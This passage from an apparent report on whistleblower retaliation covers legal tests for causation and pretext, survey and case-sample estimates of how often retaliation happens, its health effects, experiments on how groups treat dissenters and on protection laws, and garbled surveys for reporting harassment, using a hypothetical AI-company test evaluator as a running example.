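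The evaluator's transfer would probably meet this legal test. Her colleagues would see that someone who questioned a safety test lost access to the models, which is most of what makes the job worth having. If the company had instead sent her to test its next model with the same access, her claim would probably fail, however much she disliked her new manager. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the statute in White's case, protects complaints about discrimination, so it would not cover an email about version numbers. The test is still a sensible way to judge such a transfer, because it essentially measures whether the transfer would deter employees from raising concerns.

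### Whether the report caused it

*Murray v. UBS* (2024) concerned whether an employee must prove the employer's motive. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, said colleagues had pressed him to slant his reports, and UBS later dismissed him. He sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud. A jury found for him, but the Second Circuit appeals court overturned the verdict because the trial court had not required him to prove that UBS acted with "retaliatory intent".

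The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision on 8 February 2024. An employee must prove that the report was a contributing factor in the employer's action, but need not prove retaliatory intent, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*. Justice Sotomayor's opinion gave the example of an employer who thinks a whistleblower would be happier in a job without reporting duties to the securities regulator, a motive that is no defence if the employer acted because of the report.

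This matters especially for reassignment, because managers can easily describe a transfer as a favour. McDonald testified that Dorsey thought he would be better off working on problems at the plant. Suppose the evaluator's company is publicly traded and her email also warned that it was misleading shareholders about its tests, which could bring her under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The head of release testifies that he likes her, and moved her because the argument over the tests was making her miserable. Under *Murray*, his testimony helps to prove her case. The company can still win by showing that it would have moved her anyway, which Delta failed to show in Petitt's case. The act borrows that rule from the airline law Petitt used.

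In February 2025, the Second Circuit threw out Murray's verdict for a second time, along with an award of $903,300 and $1.77 million for legal bills (Insurance Journal, 2025). The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. The appeals judges held that a factor must actually help to cause the decision. Eight other federal appeals courts use the broader definition, according to the *Murray v. UBS Securities Petition* (2025). In it, Murray asked the Supreme Court to settle the disagreement, but the Court declined on 24 November 2025.

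The evaluator's chances may therefore depend on where she sues. The head of release might admit that her email annoyed him but insist that he had already chosen her for the manuals team. Jurors given the broader definition could still find for her, because annoyance tends to affect such choices. In New York, which is in the Second Circuit, jurors would have to believe that his annoyance actually affected the decision.

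### The signs of pretext

Managers seldom write down that they are moving someone for making a report, so investigators usually have to infer the motive from the circumstances. Each of the usual signs can wrongly implicate or clear an employer.

Courts often begin with timing. A transfer within days of a report is suspicious, as Clement's was. But people tend to raise alarms when something has gone wrong, which is also when organisations reorganise. Thiokol changed the duties of several hundred employees after the accident, and would have changed many of them even if nobody had testified. An employee who hears that her job is at risk may also hurry to file a report she had been putting off. A long gap is weak evidence that a transfer was innocent, because a manager can wait until nobody is watching. Some senators thought Locke meant this when he spoke about what would happen after the commission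 reported.

Departures from normal procedure are often more informative. If a company always discusses a move with the employee and writes a job description first, it should be able to explain why it did neither for the evaluator. But it is hard to establish what is normal. Very little is normal after a fatal accident, and an AI company that rearranges its teams every few months may have no settled practice to depart from. A careful company can also retaliate within the rules, as Delta did when it grounded Petitt under a clause in the union contract.

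Investigators can also compare the dissenter with colleagues in a similar position. At Thiokol, Thompson had opposed the launch and testified about it, yet he kept his assignment. The company also moved people who had supported the launch, and the Los Angeles Times' *Morton Thiokol Demotes Some Who Approved Shuttle Launch* reported that some were demoted. Both facts help Thiokol less than they appear to. A company has obvious reasons to move managers who approved a disastrous launch, but those reasons do not apply to the engineers who opposed it. Thompson's case also weakens Thiokol's explanation that it feared friction between NASA and its critics. By Boisjoly's account, the company sent him home after the February hearings but left Thompson working at NASA's Huntsville centre. Perhaps Thompson was more tactful, or perhaps Thiokol objected to the memos that Boisjoly had given the commission,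 for which he says Garrison later scolded him.

Sometimes a dissenter has no colleagues in the same position to compare with. Thiokol, for example, had only one director of its booster motor project. In a mass reassignment like the Interior Department's, an investigator can compare the dissenter with many colleagues. It is more useful to check whether the other 49 or so went to jobs that matched their skills than to count how many people moved, because an investigator who looks only at the count will miss a dissenter hidden among them.

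An employer whose reasons keep changing may be inventing them. McDonald first heard no reason, then heard that staying away from Huntsville was best for both sides. The public later heard about a reorganisation and friction with NASA. These reasons could all be true, because most decisions have several causes and managers who answer separately will mention different ones. A single plausible reason can also mislead. Bob Ebeling, another Thiokol engineer, complained to Dorsey after losing the team that worked on the seals. Dorsey told him that Ebeling had too much to do and another manager had too little. "At the time it seemed logical," Ebeling told the commission, though he still suspected that testifying had something to do with it.

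Finally, investigators ask who made the decision and what that person knew. Someone who has never heard of a report cannot be punishing its author, but may be relying on somebody who is. Suppose a personnel director picks the evaluator for the manuals team from a list of staff with low scores for teamwork. The director knows nothing about her email, but the head of release lowered her score the morning after he read it. An investigator who interviewed only the director would wrongly clear the company. Conversely, when everybody knows who spoke up, a manager's knowledge can wrongly suggest retaliation. After the public hearings in February, any manager at Thiokol would have known who had testified. That includes Dorsey, who came out of retirement after the accident and had no launch decision to defend.

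## How often retaliation happens: surveys, interviews and samples of known cases

Petitt, Boisjoly and Clement became known because raising a concern went badly for them, so their cases cannot show what usually happens to employees who do so. Estimates of the share who face retaliation range from about a fifth to all. Most of that variation comes from differences in how researchers found their respondents and what they counted as retaliation.

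### Samples of known whistleblowers

The highest estimate, 100 per cent, comes from a survey of 35 people who had contacted Whistleblowers Australia after a publicity campaign. *Whistleblowing* (Lennane, 1993) reports that all of them had suffered for reporting. Employers had dismissed eight and demoted ten, and another ten had resigned or retired early with illnesses that Lennane attributed to their treatment. For 29 of the 35, the trouble started straight after their first internal complaint. Only 17 ever approached the media, so media coverage can't explain most of the retaliation.

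People tend to contact a support group when they need support. An employee whose manager thanked her and fixed the problem has no reason to answer such an appeal, and may never think of herself as a whistleblower. Lennane also had a personal stake. She lost her job at a Sydney hospital in 1990 for publicly criticising cuts, and then became the association's founding president, according to a biographical note to Lennane (2000), a later paper on psychiatrists who work for employers. Her counts are still good evidence of how bad retaliation can be and how early it can begin, but they can't establish the risk for somebody who has not yet reported.

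The American sociologist Joyce Rothschild, who worked with Terance Miethe, found her respondents in a similar way. In the early 1990s, Parade magazine printed the phone number of a support service for would-be whistleblowers. Nearly 1,000 people called, and the man who ran the service shared their numbers with her. Her study covered 394 whistleblowers and 218 people who had seen wrongdoing and kept quiet. In *Whistleblowing is bound to increase* (Joshi, 2005), she said that employers had fired or forced out 69 per cent of those who reported internally and 84 per cent of those who reported externally.

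The gap between those two figures may not be a reason to keep a complaint inside the organisation, because some of Rothschild's external reporters may have lost their jobs before they went outside. An employee whose manager has already punished her has more reason to contact a regulator. In the 30 cases that Beri and Baker collected, half of the first reports were internal, while at least 83 per cent of the last reports went to outsiders.

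In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales started with 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, instead of relying on volunteers. They read about 800 news articles on each fraud and worked out who had first brought it to light. In 27 cases it was an employee. Ten of these employees concealed their identity. Of the other 17, 14 (82 per cent) said that the company had fired them, pressed them into quitting or significantly changed their duties.

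This is a small number of people making allegations about their former employers. Around five of them had sued for wrongful dismissal, and Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether the company had fired them for raising the matter internally or they had exposed the fraud in revenge for being fired. The sample also includes only frauds that led to a shareholder lawsuit, and excludes suits that settled for less than $3 million. It therefore misses cases where, for example, an accountant warned her finance director about a false entry and he corrected it.

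Beri and Baker's rate is lower, at 57 to 67 per cent. They confirmed retaliation in 17 of their 30 cases and couldn't determine whether it happened in three more, which only the higher figure counts. The most common forms were harassment, in at least 27 per cent of cases, and unjust dismissal, in at least 20 per cent. At least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing helped the careers of at least 17 per cent, including Erin Brockovich, who never worked for the gas company she exposed.

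The sample of famous whistleblowers has a lower rate of retaliation than the callers to a helpline. This is partly because Beri and Baker left a field blank if their sources were unclear, whereas Rothschild asked people directly. Calling a helpline may also select more strongly for retaliation than fame does, because people call when they are in trouble or expect to be, while a whistleblower can become famous for being right about something important.

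Beri and Baker's sample is biased towards famous, successful cases, but they point out that other research found similar motives, including a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers by Kesselheim and colleagues. However, those 26 had all filed lawsuits under a law that pays whistleblowers a share of the money recovered, so they were hardly typical either.

### Surveys of whole workforces

The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, has surveyed random samples of federal workers for decades. It received 13,432 replies in 1992 and about 42,000 in 2010. Its surveys also reach people whose reports of wrongdoing went well.

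In a 2010 survey reported in the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011), 11 per cent of respondents said they had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the past year. About 65 per cent of these observers told somebody, and 43 per cent of those who did said that others had identified them as the source. Of those identified, 36 per cent said that management had punished or threatened them for the disclosure. That works out to about 15 per cent of everyone who told somebody, assuming that nobody suffered reprisals without being identified. The 15 per cent is a share of a group that includes some people who had told only a friend or relative.

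The results depend almost as much on how the question is worded as on who is asked. The Board also gave identified reporters a list and asked them to tick whatever had happened to them as a result. Of these, 22 per cent ticked an actual reprisal and 13 per cent a threat, while 29 per cent said their supervisor was unhappy, 7 per cent said management gave them credit, and 44 per cent said nothing had happened.

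The trend over time is less clear. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Whistleblowing in the Federal Government* (1993) puts the rate of retaliation at 24 per cent for 1983 and 37 per cent for 1992, both as shares of everyone who had reported. But the Board's 2011 report describes the 1992 figure as a share of identified reporters only. The rise between 1983 and 1992 may be real, but its size is unreliable. A later Board report found that perceptions of reprisal for whistleblowing rose from 8.1 per cent in 2010 to 14.3 per cent in 2016, according to Whistleblower Network News. These figures can't be a continuation of the earlier series, because the Board also gives a figure of 36 per cent for 2010.

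The Board also asked people who reported a reprisal or threat what form it took. Respondents could choose several forms, and these are the shares who said they had experienced each one.

| Form of reprisal | 1992 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Shunning by co-workers or managers | 48.8% | 63.5% |
| Verbal harassment or intimidation | 47.6% | 54.3% |
| Poor performance appraisal | 48.2% | 50.3% |
| Less desirable or less important duties | 36.1% | 45.9% |
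| Transfer to a different job with less desirable duties | 22.9% | 29.1% |
| Move to another part of the country or abroad | 5.2% | 13.7% |
| Demotion | 3.1% | 14.8% |
| Dismissal | 0.7% | 8.9% |
| Fitness-for-duty examination | 1.6% | 6.1% |

In these results, shunning and worse duties, which Boisjoly and Clement described, are many times more common than examinations like the one Delta ordered for Petitt. About 400 people answered this question in 2010, so the 6.1 per cent figure for examinations represents roughly 24 people, or about 2 per cent of all identified reporters that year. The 1992 figure probably represents fewer than ten people. The question did not distinguish psychiatric examinations from physical ones.

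The apparent fourfold rise in examinations deserves some caution, although chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The Board gives a margin of error of five percentage points for a group of 400, but that applies to answers near 50 per cent. For an answer near 6 per cent, the margin is closer to two points. Every other form of retaliation in the table rose too, and the share who said that managers had denied them training doubled from 19 to 40 per cent. Agencies may have been using more methods against each person, or respondents may have ticked more boxes. The share who said that someone had threatened them with an examination fell slightly, from 2.0 to 1.4 per cent.

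The dismissal figure certainly understates how many people lose their jobs after reporting wrongdoing. The Board drew its sample from current employees, so a dismissed employee could answer only if she had won her job back or found another government job. The Board called the 8.9 per cent "odd" for this reason. Federal employees are also harder to dismiss than most workers, so their managers may rely on other forms of retaliation.

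Australian researchers have produced two national studies called Whistling While They Work. When the first appeared in 2007, its leader, A. J. Brown, announced that 22 per cent of the public-sector whistleblowers surveyed said managers or colleagues had treated them badly (Queensland Crime and Corruption Commission, 2007). The other 78 per cent reported the same treatment as before or better. Brown called the figure for bad treatment "still too high" but much lower than expected. The project's book, *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector*, describes a widespread belief that "every whistleblower is destined to suffer".

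The second study drew on 17,778 people in 46 organisations in Australia and New Zealand, including companies and charities. Third Sector reported that 81.6 per cent of whistleblowers had suffered negative repercussions and 42 per cent had been treated unfairly, about four times and twice the rate in the first study roughly a decade earlier. The increase is more likely to come from the wider range of employers and a broader definition of harm than from a rise in retaliation. Brown told a conference that the share of public-sector whistleblowers who suffered mistreatment had changed little since the first study, according to IBAC's *Organisational culture key to whistleblower wellbeing*. The 81.6 per cent is also not directly comparable with Dyck and colleagues' 82 per cent, because it includes anyone who suffered a negative consequence, while theirs counts people who lost their jobs or saw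 their duties change.

In a survey that Miceli co-wrote, women who reported wrongdoing suffered more retaliation than men who did, according to INFORMS, an association of operations researchers. Seniority did not protect the women, although Near and Miceli's theory of power would suggest that senior women have less to fear. Among both men and women, those with less support from colleagues suffered more severe retaliation.

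Some surveys fall between the two designs. BMA Scotland's *Bullied and blacklisted* (2024) describes an online survey that drew 436 responses from members of the doctors' union. As repercussions of whistleblowing, 56 per cent reported bullying by managers and 39 per cent reported "questioning of mental state". The second figure is more than six times the American rate for fitness-for-duty examinations. Part of the difference is surely real, because a manager can question somebody's sanity without ordering an examination. But the union does not say whether the percentages refer to all respondents or only to those who had reported something. Just over half of the respondents had some experience of whistleblowing, which suggests that doctors with a grievance were more likely to reply. The union's chair, who led the research, had been a whistleblower himself.

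All these surveys depend on what employees believe about their managers' motives. The Board suggests that some respondents may have mistaken an ordinary decision for a reprisal because nobody explained it, or may have counted conduct that the law does not forbid. Employees can also miss retaliation. If the evaluator never learned that the head of release had lowered her teamwork score, she would report no retaliation.

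The Board also questioned people who see many such cases and have no personal grievance. It asked people in the offices of inspectors general, which investigate fraud and waste inside federal agencies, what they would advise someone they deeply cared about who was considering a disclosure to their office. Many would encourage it, but most added a warning about the consequences.

### How both rates can be true

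Suppose 1,000 employees report a problem and their employers retaliate against 200 of them. Forty of those 200 sue, ring a helpline or talk to a journalist, so a researcher can later find them. Most of the 800 who suffered no retaliation have no reason to do any of these things, and the researcher can find only ten of them. The researcher studies these 50 people and finds that 40 of them, or 80 per cent, suffered retaliation, although the rate among all 1,000 was 20 per cent.

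In this example, a reporter who suffers retaliation is 16 times as likely to become known as one who does not, since 40 out of 200 is 20 per cent and 10 out of 800 is 1.25 per cent. If *r* is the true rate of retaliation and *k* is this ratio, the rate among known cases is

*rk* / (*rk* + 1 − *r*).

If *k* is 16, a true retaliation rate of 10 per cent becomes a rate of 64 per cent among known cases, and a true rate of 36 per cent becomes 90 per cent. Both rates among known cases look alarming, even though one true rate is more than three times the other. Nobody has measured *k*, and it probably differs between a helpline, a newspaper archive and a list of famous whistleblowers. Without *k*, researchers can't calculate the true rate from known cases.

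Workforce surveys can understate retaliation because they miss people who have already lost their jobs. Suppose 1,000 employees report wrongdoing and 200 of them suffer retaliation, a rate of 20 per cent. If 60 of those 200 lose their jobs before the survey, it covers 940 reporters, of whom 140 suffered retaliation, and gives a rate of about 15 per cent. How the researcher defines retaliation can change the rate much more. If colleagues avoided another 300 of the original 1,000 for a few weeks, and the researcher counts that as retaliation, the rate rises from 20 to 50 per cent.

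For an employee deciding whether to report, workforce surveys are a better guide than samples of known cases. The surveys suggest that between a fifth and two-fifths of people who report feel that managers or colleagues punished them or treated them unfairly. The higher figures are for people whose managers know who they are. Most of these respondents worked for governments. In a private company that can dismiss staff easily, the overall rate might be similar but the penalties harsher. Samples of known cases are more useful for learning what severe retaliation looks like and how long it lasts.

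### Distress as evidence against the whistleblower

Few employees in these surveys had to see a doctor chosen by their employer. But even when the employer doesn't order an examination, retaliation can damage an employee's mental health, and the employer can then use that damage to discredit her.

Three researchers studied this process by interviewing 22 whistleblowers in the United States and Europe. They found interviewees through internet searches, advocacy groups and introductions from earlier interviewees, and read press reports and court transcripts before each meeting. One interviewee, whom they call Peter, was a senior risk executive at a British bank and had warned repeatedly about dangerous lending. The bank made him redundant. After he brought a legal claim, the bank's own auditors were supposed to examine his warnings, but wrote largely about him and concluded that he was unreasonable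 and overly emotional. In the months that followed he drank heavily, slept badly and could not think straight, which might have made the auditors' description convincing to anyone who met him then.

The loop usually begins with isolation. Michael, who reported money laundering at an American firm, described being at home on leave and going over the dispute all day, while his former colleagues had work to do and thought about it much less. He said this made him self-obsessed and somewhat paranoid. If the evaluator's company sends her home after her email about the version numbers, she may ring colleagues late at night and read meaning into their silence. A manager who hears about the calls can present them as the reason for keeping her away, and she is likely to make more calls the longer she is away.

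Several interviewees learned to hide their anger because they expected people to take any outburst as a sign of illness. Some asked the researchers to leave out their mental health problems, even though they would not be named in the published account. Tudor, who was off work with depression for three years, let friends think he had left his bank with a redundancy payment.

A whistleblower who hides the harm she suffered also hides what her employer did. To win damages, she may have to prove that retaliation made her ill, but the employer can use the medical evidence to argue that she was never reliable. Even a sick note for stress can be misused, so a doctor has to word it carefully. One Scottish doctor told BMA Scotland that, during a sick leave review, an employer had tried to discuss concerns the doctor had raised.

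Composure doesn't always help either. Lennane quotes a psychiatrist who found a whistleblower cooperative and cheerful, and took this as a sign that the man could make his views sound plausible to people who did not know him well. Another psychiatrist found no history of personality difficulties and attributed this to the patient's "defensiveness". These extracts show that an examiner who has already made up his mind can find a symptom in the patient's manner, whether or not the patient is composed. Lennane chose them to make a case against such doctors, so they don't show how the profession usually behaves.

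Lennane answers these diagnoses by looking at when the suspicion began. A paranoid personality disorder should appear throughout a person's adult life and in all parts of it, including at home. Someone who worked without trouble for twenty years and became suspicious only after her employer began to punish her does not fit that description. It is also not a delusion to believe that managers are acting against you if they are. The argument is sound, but it helps only people with an untroubled past.

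The interviews explain how the loop works but can't show how common it is. The researchers chose people who already saw themselves as whistleblowers, and did not interview their employers. They also acknowledged that they may have encouraged interviewees to describe ordinary misery in medical terms by grouping many kinds of suffering under "mental health" and inviting them to workshops where a psychiatrist spoke.

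### Whether retaliation causes the illness

Many of the whistleblowers whose health has been studied were unwell. In Lennane's sample of 35, 29 people averaged 5.3 stress-related symptoms at first and 3.6 by the time of the survey. Seventeen had considered suicide. Rothschild told Joshi that 84 per cent of the whistleblowers she studied had suffered severe depression or anxiety, 69 per cent a decline in physical health and 66 per cent a severe financial decline. According to Beri and Baker, half of the pharmaceutical whistleblowers Kesselheim studied reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia.

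Retaliation is the most natural explanation, and it is probably right for many of these people. But illness may also have come first. Someone already anxious might notice dangers that others miss, or find it harder to let a matter drop. She might also be an easier target for a manager, or more likely to call a helpline afterwards. Discovering that an employer is poisoning a river or cheating patients is also distressing, whether or not anyone retaliates.

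None of these studies measured people's health before they reported wrongdoing. The closest evidence is Lennane's finding that 15 of her respondents were on long-term medication they had not been prescribed before. This suggests a change, but it relies on people's own accounts and does not identify the cause. A low current income or a broken marriage is also hard to interpret, because either could be a result of retaliation or an independent source of stress.

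Comparing whistleblowers with one another helps a little in identifying what harms their health. *The Negative Health Effects of External Whistleblowing* surveys whistleblowers whom the news media had identified, and examines whether dismissal, income, time and the number of colleagues who reported together affect the harm. If dismissed whistleblowers are sicker than those who kept their jobs, dismissal is a plausible cause, but employers may also find it easier to dismiss someone who was already taking a lot of sick leave.

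A better design would follow a large workforce for years, with regular health checks, and wait for some workers to see wrongdoing. Researchers could then compare those who reported it with those who kept quiet, and compare each group's health with its own earlier records. The silent observers matter because they share the shock of the discovery but not the retaliation. Rothschild interviewed 218 of them, but only after they had seen the wrongdoing.

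The evidence about an individual can be much better than the evidence about whistleblowers in general. Pilots need regular medical certificates, so Petitt had a health record from before she wrote her safety report.

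## Experiments on how groups treat dissenters and how protection changes reporting

Surveys and interviews show that colleagues shun many people who report wrongdoing. Experiments are better suited to showing why this happens and whether stronger protection would lead to more reports.

### Arguing with a dissenter, then dropping him

In *Deviation, Rejection, and Communication* (1951), the American psychologist Stanley Schachter described clubs he had set up for male students. At the first meeting of each club, the members discussed how to treat a young offender. Three of the participants were secretly working for Schachter. One agreed with the majority throughout. Another began at the opposite extreme and let the others persuade him. The third took the same extreme position and refused to change it.

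Members at first talked to the holdout more than to anyone else, trying to change his mind. In clubs whose members cared about the group and the subject, those who ended up rejecting him gradually stopped. When Schachter asked members whom they would keep if the club had to shrink, they ranked the holdout lowest. They also tended to give him the dullest committee work. They did not treat the convert this way, so they seem to have been punishing persistence more than the opinion.

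Wesselmann and colleagues repeated Schachter's experiment in 2014. According to FORRT's *Deviation, rejection, and communication*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, their groups also voted against the dissenter, though the effect was smaller, and the conversation tended to follow Schachter's pattern. The committee result, which is the closest to retaliatory reassignment, did not reappear, so Schachter's experiment is poor evidence about why employers gave McDonald and Clement worse jobs.

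The clubs also argued about a question of values, which nobody could settle by looking something up, but a sceptical colleague can check the evaluator's claim that two version numbers differ. A club of near-strangers loses little by dropping an irritating member, whereas Thiokol needed engineers who understood its seals. However, the students had no careers or launch date to protect, and people who do may treat dissenters more harshly.

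### People who took part and people who watched

In the first study in *The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008), participants made a speech that contradicted their own views and then judged someone who had refused on principle to do so. They disliked the refuser, while observers who had not taken part preferred the refuser to someone who had obeyed.

In another of their experiments, participants saw photographs and descriptions of three burglary suspects and had to pick the most likely culprit. Two suspects were white, and the third was a Black man described as having a criminal record and no alibi (Reinhart 2017, *Resenting moral rebels*). Participants then read a form that another participant had supposedly filled in. On some forms this person had chosen the Black suspect, and on others they had refused to choose and called the task offensive.

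Observers who had not done the task again preferred the refuser. Participants who had already accused the Black suspect disliked the refuser, and *Do-gooder derogation* (2011) attributes this to their belief that the refuser would not like them. The refuser had made no comment on anyone else's choice, so the participants were reacting to criticism they had imagined. They were less hostile if they had first written about a personal quality they were proud of, which supports the idea that they felt accused.

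The evidence for all this has weakened since 2008. FORRT's *The rejection of moral rebels* lists two replications, both of which failed. One was part of a large project that repeated experiments from 100 psychology papers. This replication recruited 75 people online, divided them into groups of 20 to 28, and tested whether writing about a proud moment made them kinder to the refuser. A study with groups this small can easily miss a moderate effect. All 75 people also picked a suspect before reading the other form, so the study could not compare them with uninvolved observers, which is the comparison that matters most here. Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychological research, adds that a replication can fail because its methods differ from the original's.

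Real colleagues don't always resent a moral objector. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) describe conflicting findings, including research on punishment suggesting that an objection can please onlookers by reaffirming values they share.

### Who should judge a complaint

If Monin and colleagues are right, the head of release is the wrong person to judge the evaluator's email about the version numbers. He approved the tests, so if she is right, he approved the wrong ones. He may feel accused however politely she words the email. Someone who had no part in the tests or the launch decision should decide whether her concern is valid, because they have less reason to feel accused. The head of release can still supply records and explain them, since he probably knows the most about the tests.

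Some of the people who are involved are easy to overlook. If several of the evaluator's teammates noticed the version number and kept quiet, they resemble the participants who accused the suspect, and a panel of them may be no fairer than a manager. An executive who has promised customers a release on Friday is also involved, even if she has never seen the test log. At Delta, Graham helped decide whether to send Petitt for a psychiatric examination, although her report criticised the department he helped run.

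Uninvolved people also have biases. The observers in these studies liked the refuser, but they did not have to judge whether a factual claim was true. A judge who admires the evaluator's courage may be too quick to believe her, and one from outside the field may not understand the log. The company can reduce both problems by choosing a judge who understands the tests and asking that person to rule only on the log.

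None of this advice depends heavily on the psychology. A manager who would have to explain a failed test has an interest in concluding that it passed, whether or not he resents the person who noticed the failure.

### Protection, lies and disbelief in the laboratory

Laws against retaliation are meant to encourage people to report wrongdoing. In *Whistleblower Protection*, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) tested such a law in six versions of a game with 648 people, nearly all of them students at the University of Hamburg.

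Each round involved an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander. The employer could gain 50 points by harming the bystander. The employee chose whether to report the employer if he did this, and whether to report him if he did not. The prosecutor saw only whether there was a report, and decided whether to investigate. An investigation always revealed whether the employer had harmed the bystander. Finally, the employer could dismiss and replace the employee, who then earned nothing. The employer lost money by dismissing an employee who was more productive than the replacement, and gained by dismissing one who was less productive.

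In one version, the employer could dismiss anyone. In another, the employer could not dismiss any employee who filed a report, even a false one. Each version had 120 participants.

| | No protection | Protection for anyone who reports |
|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees who reported real misconduct | 76% | 97% |
| More productive employees who reported real misconduct | 64% | 89% |
| Less productive employees who reported an innocent employer | 23% | 81% |
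| More productive employees who reported an innocent employer | 14% | 38% |
| Share of reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |
| Misconduct that nobody detected | 29% | 38% |

Without protection, employers dismissed 30 per cent of the more productive employees who reported misconduct and 1 per cent of those who did not. They punished reporting even though each dismissal left them with a less productive worker. Protection stopped these dismissals and led to more true reports, but also to many more knowingly false ones, chiefly from employees who would otherwise have lost their jobs. Prosecutors became less willing to investigate reports, including true ones, and protection did not reduce employers' misconduct.

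The prosecutors' reluctance to investigate made sense given their payoffs. Investigating a true report left a prosecutor 10 points better off than ignoring it, while investigating a false one left her 20 points worse off. She could therefore expect to gain from investigating only if more than two-thirds of reports were true, and under protection only 58 per cent were. But each detection also saved the bystander 20 points. Counting that saving, investigation was worthwhile if more than 40 per cent of reports were true, so the prosecutors ignored many reports that were worth investigating for the group as a whole.

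A 2017 version of the paper, *Whistle-Blower Protection*, attributed prosecutors' reluctance to investigate to false claims. By 2020 Mechtenberg and colleagues had concluded that this was only part of the explanation. They had run a version of the experiment in which employees gained protection only if an investigation confirmed the misconduct. Employees then no longer gained from lying, and false reports fell to 19 per cent among the less productive employees and 5 per cent among the others. The share of reports that were true rose to 76 per cent, higher than without any protection. Yet prosecutors investigated only 79 per cent of reports, compared with 93 per cent when nobody had protection. They may have still suspected employees of reporting to save their jobs, even though few were doing so.

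Real misconduct in the game still produced plenty of reports when only employees whose concerns were confirmed were protected, but that result may not carry over to an AI company. Employees in the game knew for certain whether the employer had misbehaved, and the investigation was immediate and never wrong. The evaluator has only a suspicious line in a log, so she would risk her job by reporting it under this rule. The researchers do not recommend the rule as a policy, partly because whistleblowers can wait years for a court to establish the facts.

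For the same reason, the experiment can't show how protection affects mistaken alarms. Every false report in it was a lie. Lying also had unusually few consequences, because nobody punished it and the players changed partners every round, so a liar never acquired a reputation. The European Union's directive, by contrast, requires penalties for people who knowingly make false reports. Mechtenberg and colleagues expect fewer false claims in real workplaces.

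The stakes were small. Participants earned an average of 21 euros for a session of about 140 minutes, including 12 euros for showing up. An employee's wage in one round was worth less than three euros, and the researchers paid for only three of the 30 rounds. People might lie more readily to save a real salary, or less readily if an innocent manager could lose a real job.

The effect of protection on misconduct also depended on the job market. In two further versions, a replacement was no better than a less productive employee, so employers had less reason to dismiss a less productive employee who kept quiet. Without protection, only about one employee in twenty reported an innocent employer. Protection again increased both true and false reports and made prosecutors less responsive, but this time misconduct by employers with less productive employees fell from 50 to 32 per cent.

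A company that strengthens its protection should therefore prepare for more reports and for more scepticism among the people who handle them. If it adds no investigators, it may act on a smaller share of the reports.

### Hard garbling among garment workers

A law protects people after they report, but another approach is to collect answers so that nobody can tell who reported. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tried this at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Interviewers telephoned 2,245 workers outside working hours and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

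The researchers randomly assigned workers to different kinds of interview. Some workers simply answered yes or no. For others, the survey used hard garbling, in which the system automatically records a known share of answers as "yes". The interviewer explained this before asking the questions.

Suppose the survey covers 1,000 workers, of whom 60 are willing to say that a supervisor harassed them. Before anybody answers, the system marks 200 workers at random, and it records "yes" for each of them whatever they answer. About 12 of the marked workers would have said "yes" anyway. The other 188 would have said "no", so the final data contain 248 yeses, 60 real and 188 automatic.

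A supervisor who obtained the data and saw a "yes" beside a worker's name could not tell whether she had complained. The chance that she had would be 60 in 248, or about 24 per cent, compared with 100 per cent without garbling. Her protection is incomplete, because a "yes" still means she is more likely than the average worker to have complained, and a vindictive supervisor could punish everyone with a "yes". But she can truthfully say that the system produces most of the "yes" answers.

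The researchers can still recover the total. If *g* is the share of answers that the system marks and *R* is the share of recorded yeses, the share of workers who meant to say "yes" is

(*R* − *g*) / (1 − *g*).

In the example, *g* is 0.2 and *R* is 0.248. Subtracting gives 0.048, and dividing by 0.8 gives 0.06, or 60 workers in 1,000. The division is necessary because the automatic yeses hide some of the real ones.

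Fixing the number of marks makes the estimate much more precise. If the system made a separate random decision for each worker, it might mark 185 people or 215, and this variation alone would typically put the estimate off by about 1.5 percentage points, a large error when the true figure is 6 per cent. With exactly 200 marks, the typical error from garbling falls to about 0.4 points. In Bangladesh, the system sorted workers by team and sex, then marked two in every ten consecutive answers. But fixing the number also makes a leak more revealing. If a supervisor knew that the system had marked two members of a team, and saw three yeses, he would know that at least one person had complained.

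In an older technique, the respondent does the randomising. She might roll a die in private, say "yes" if it lands on one or two, and otherwise tell the truth. But a frightened worker can ignore the die and say "no". If most people do this, nearly every remaining "yes" is genuine and the protection disappears. With hard garbling, the system records some "yes" answers even if every worker says "no", but workers have to trust the organisation that runs the system.

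### What happened in Bangladesh

When interviewers asked in the ordinary way, 9.9 per cent of workers reported threats, 1.5 per cent physical harassment and 1.8 per cent sexual harassment. Hard garbling raised these rates by 4.5, 4.4 and 4.8 percentage points, so reports of threats rose by 45 per cent and reports of physical and sexual harassment almost quadrupled.

The researchers also tried leaving out questions that identified a worker's team and supervisor, and having the interviewer chat with the worker about family and hobbies first. Neither had a clear effect on reporting overall. Chatting may have increased reporting among women and reduced it among men, perhaps because all the interviewers were women.

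Workers may have answered more freely because the interviewer told them the system was safe, not because they understood how it worked. But over 90 per cent of workers in the garbled interviews correctly answered both questions about the method, and the effects remained when the researchers counted anyone who got either question wrong as having said "no" to the garbled questions. The interviewers also asked every worker, without garbling, a sensitive question about requests for leave. Workers who had just answered the garbled questions were no more likely than the others to say "yes" to it. Boudreau and colleagues still consider the matter unsettled, and suggest a trial with the same reassuring words but only one automatic "yes" in a hundred.

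The formula removes the automatic yeses but not lies or mistakes, because it recovers only the answers workers meant to give. The researchers assumed that nobody invented harassment, partly because reporting it carries a heavy stigma in these factories. They also looked for signs that workers were making false reports against supervisors whose jobs they might want. Workers with that motive should mostly have had at least eight years of schooling, which the factories informally expect of supervisors, but garbling had no consistently larger effect on workers with that much schooling. This is reassuring, though the test would miss malicious reports made for other reasons.

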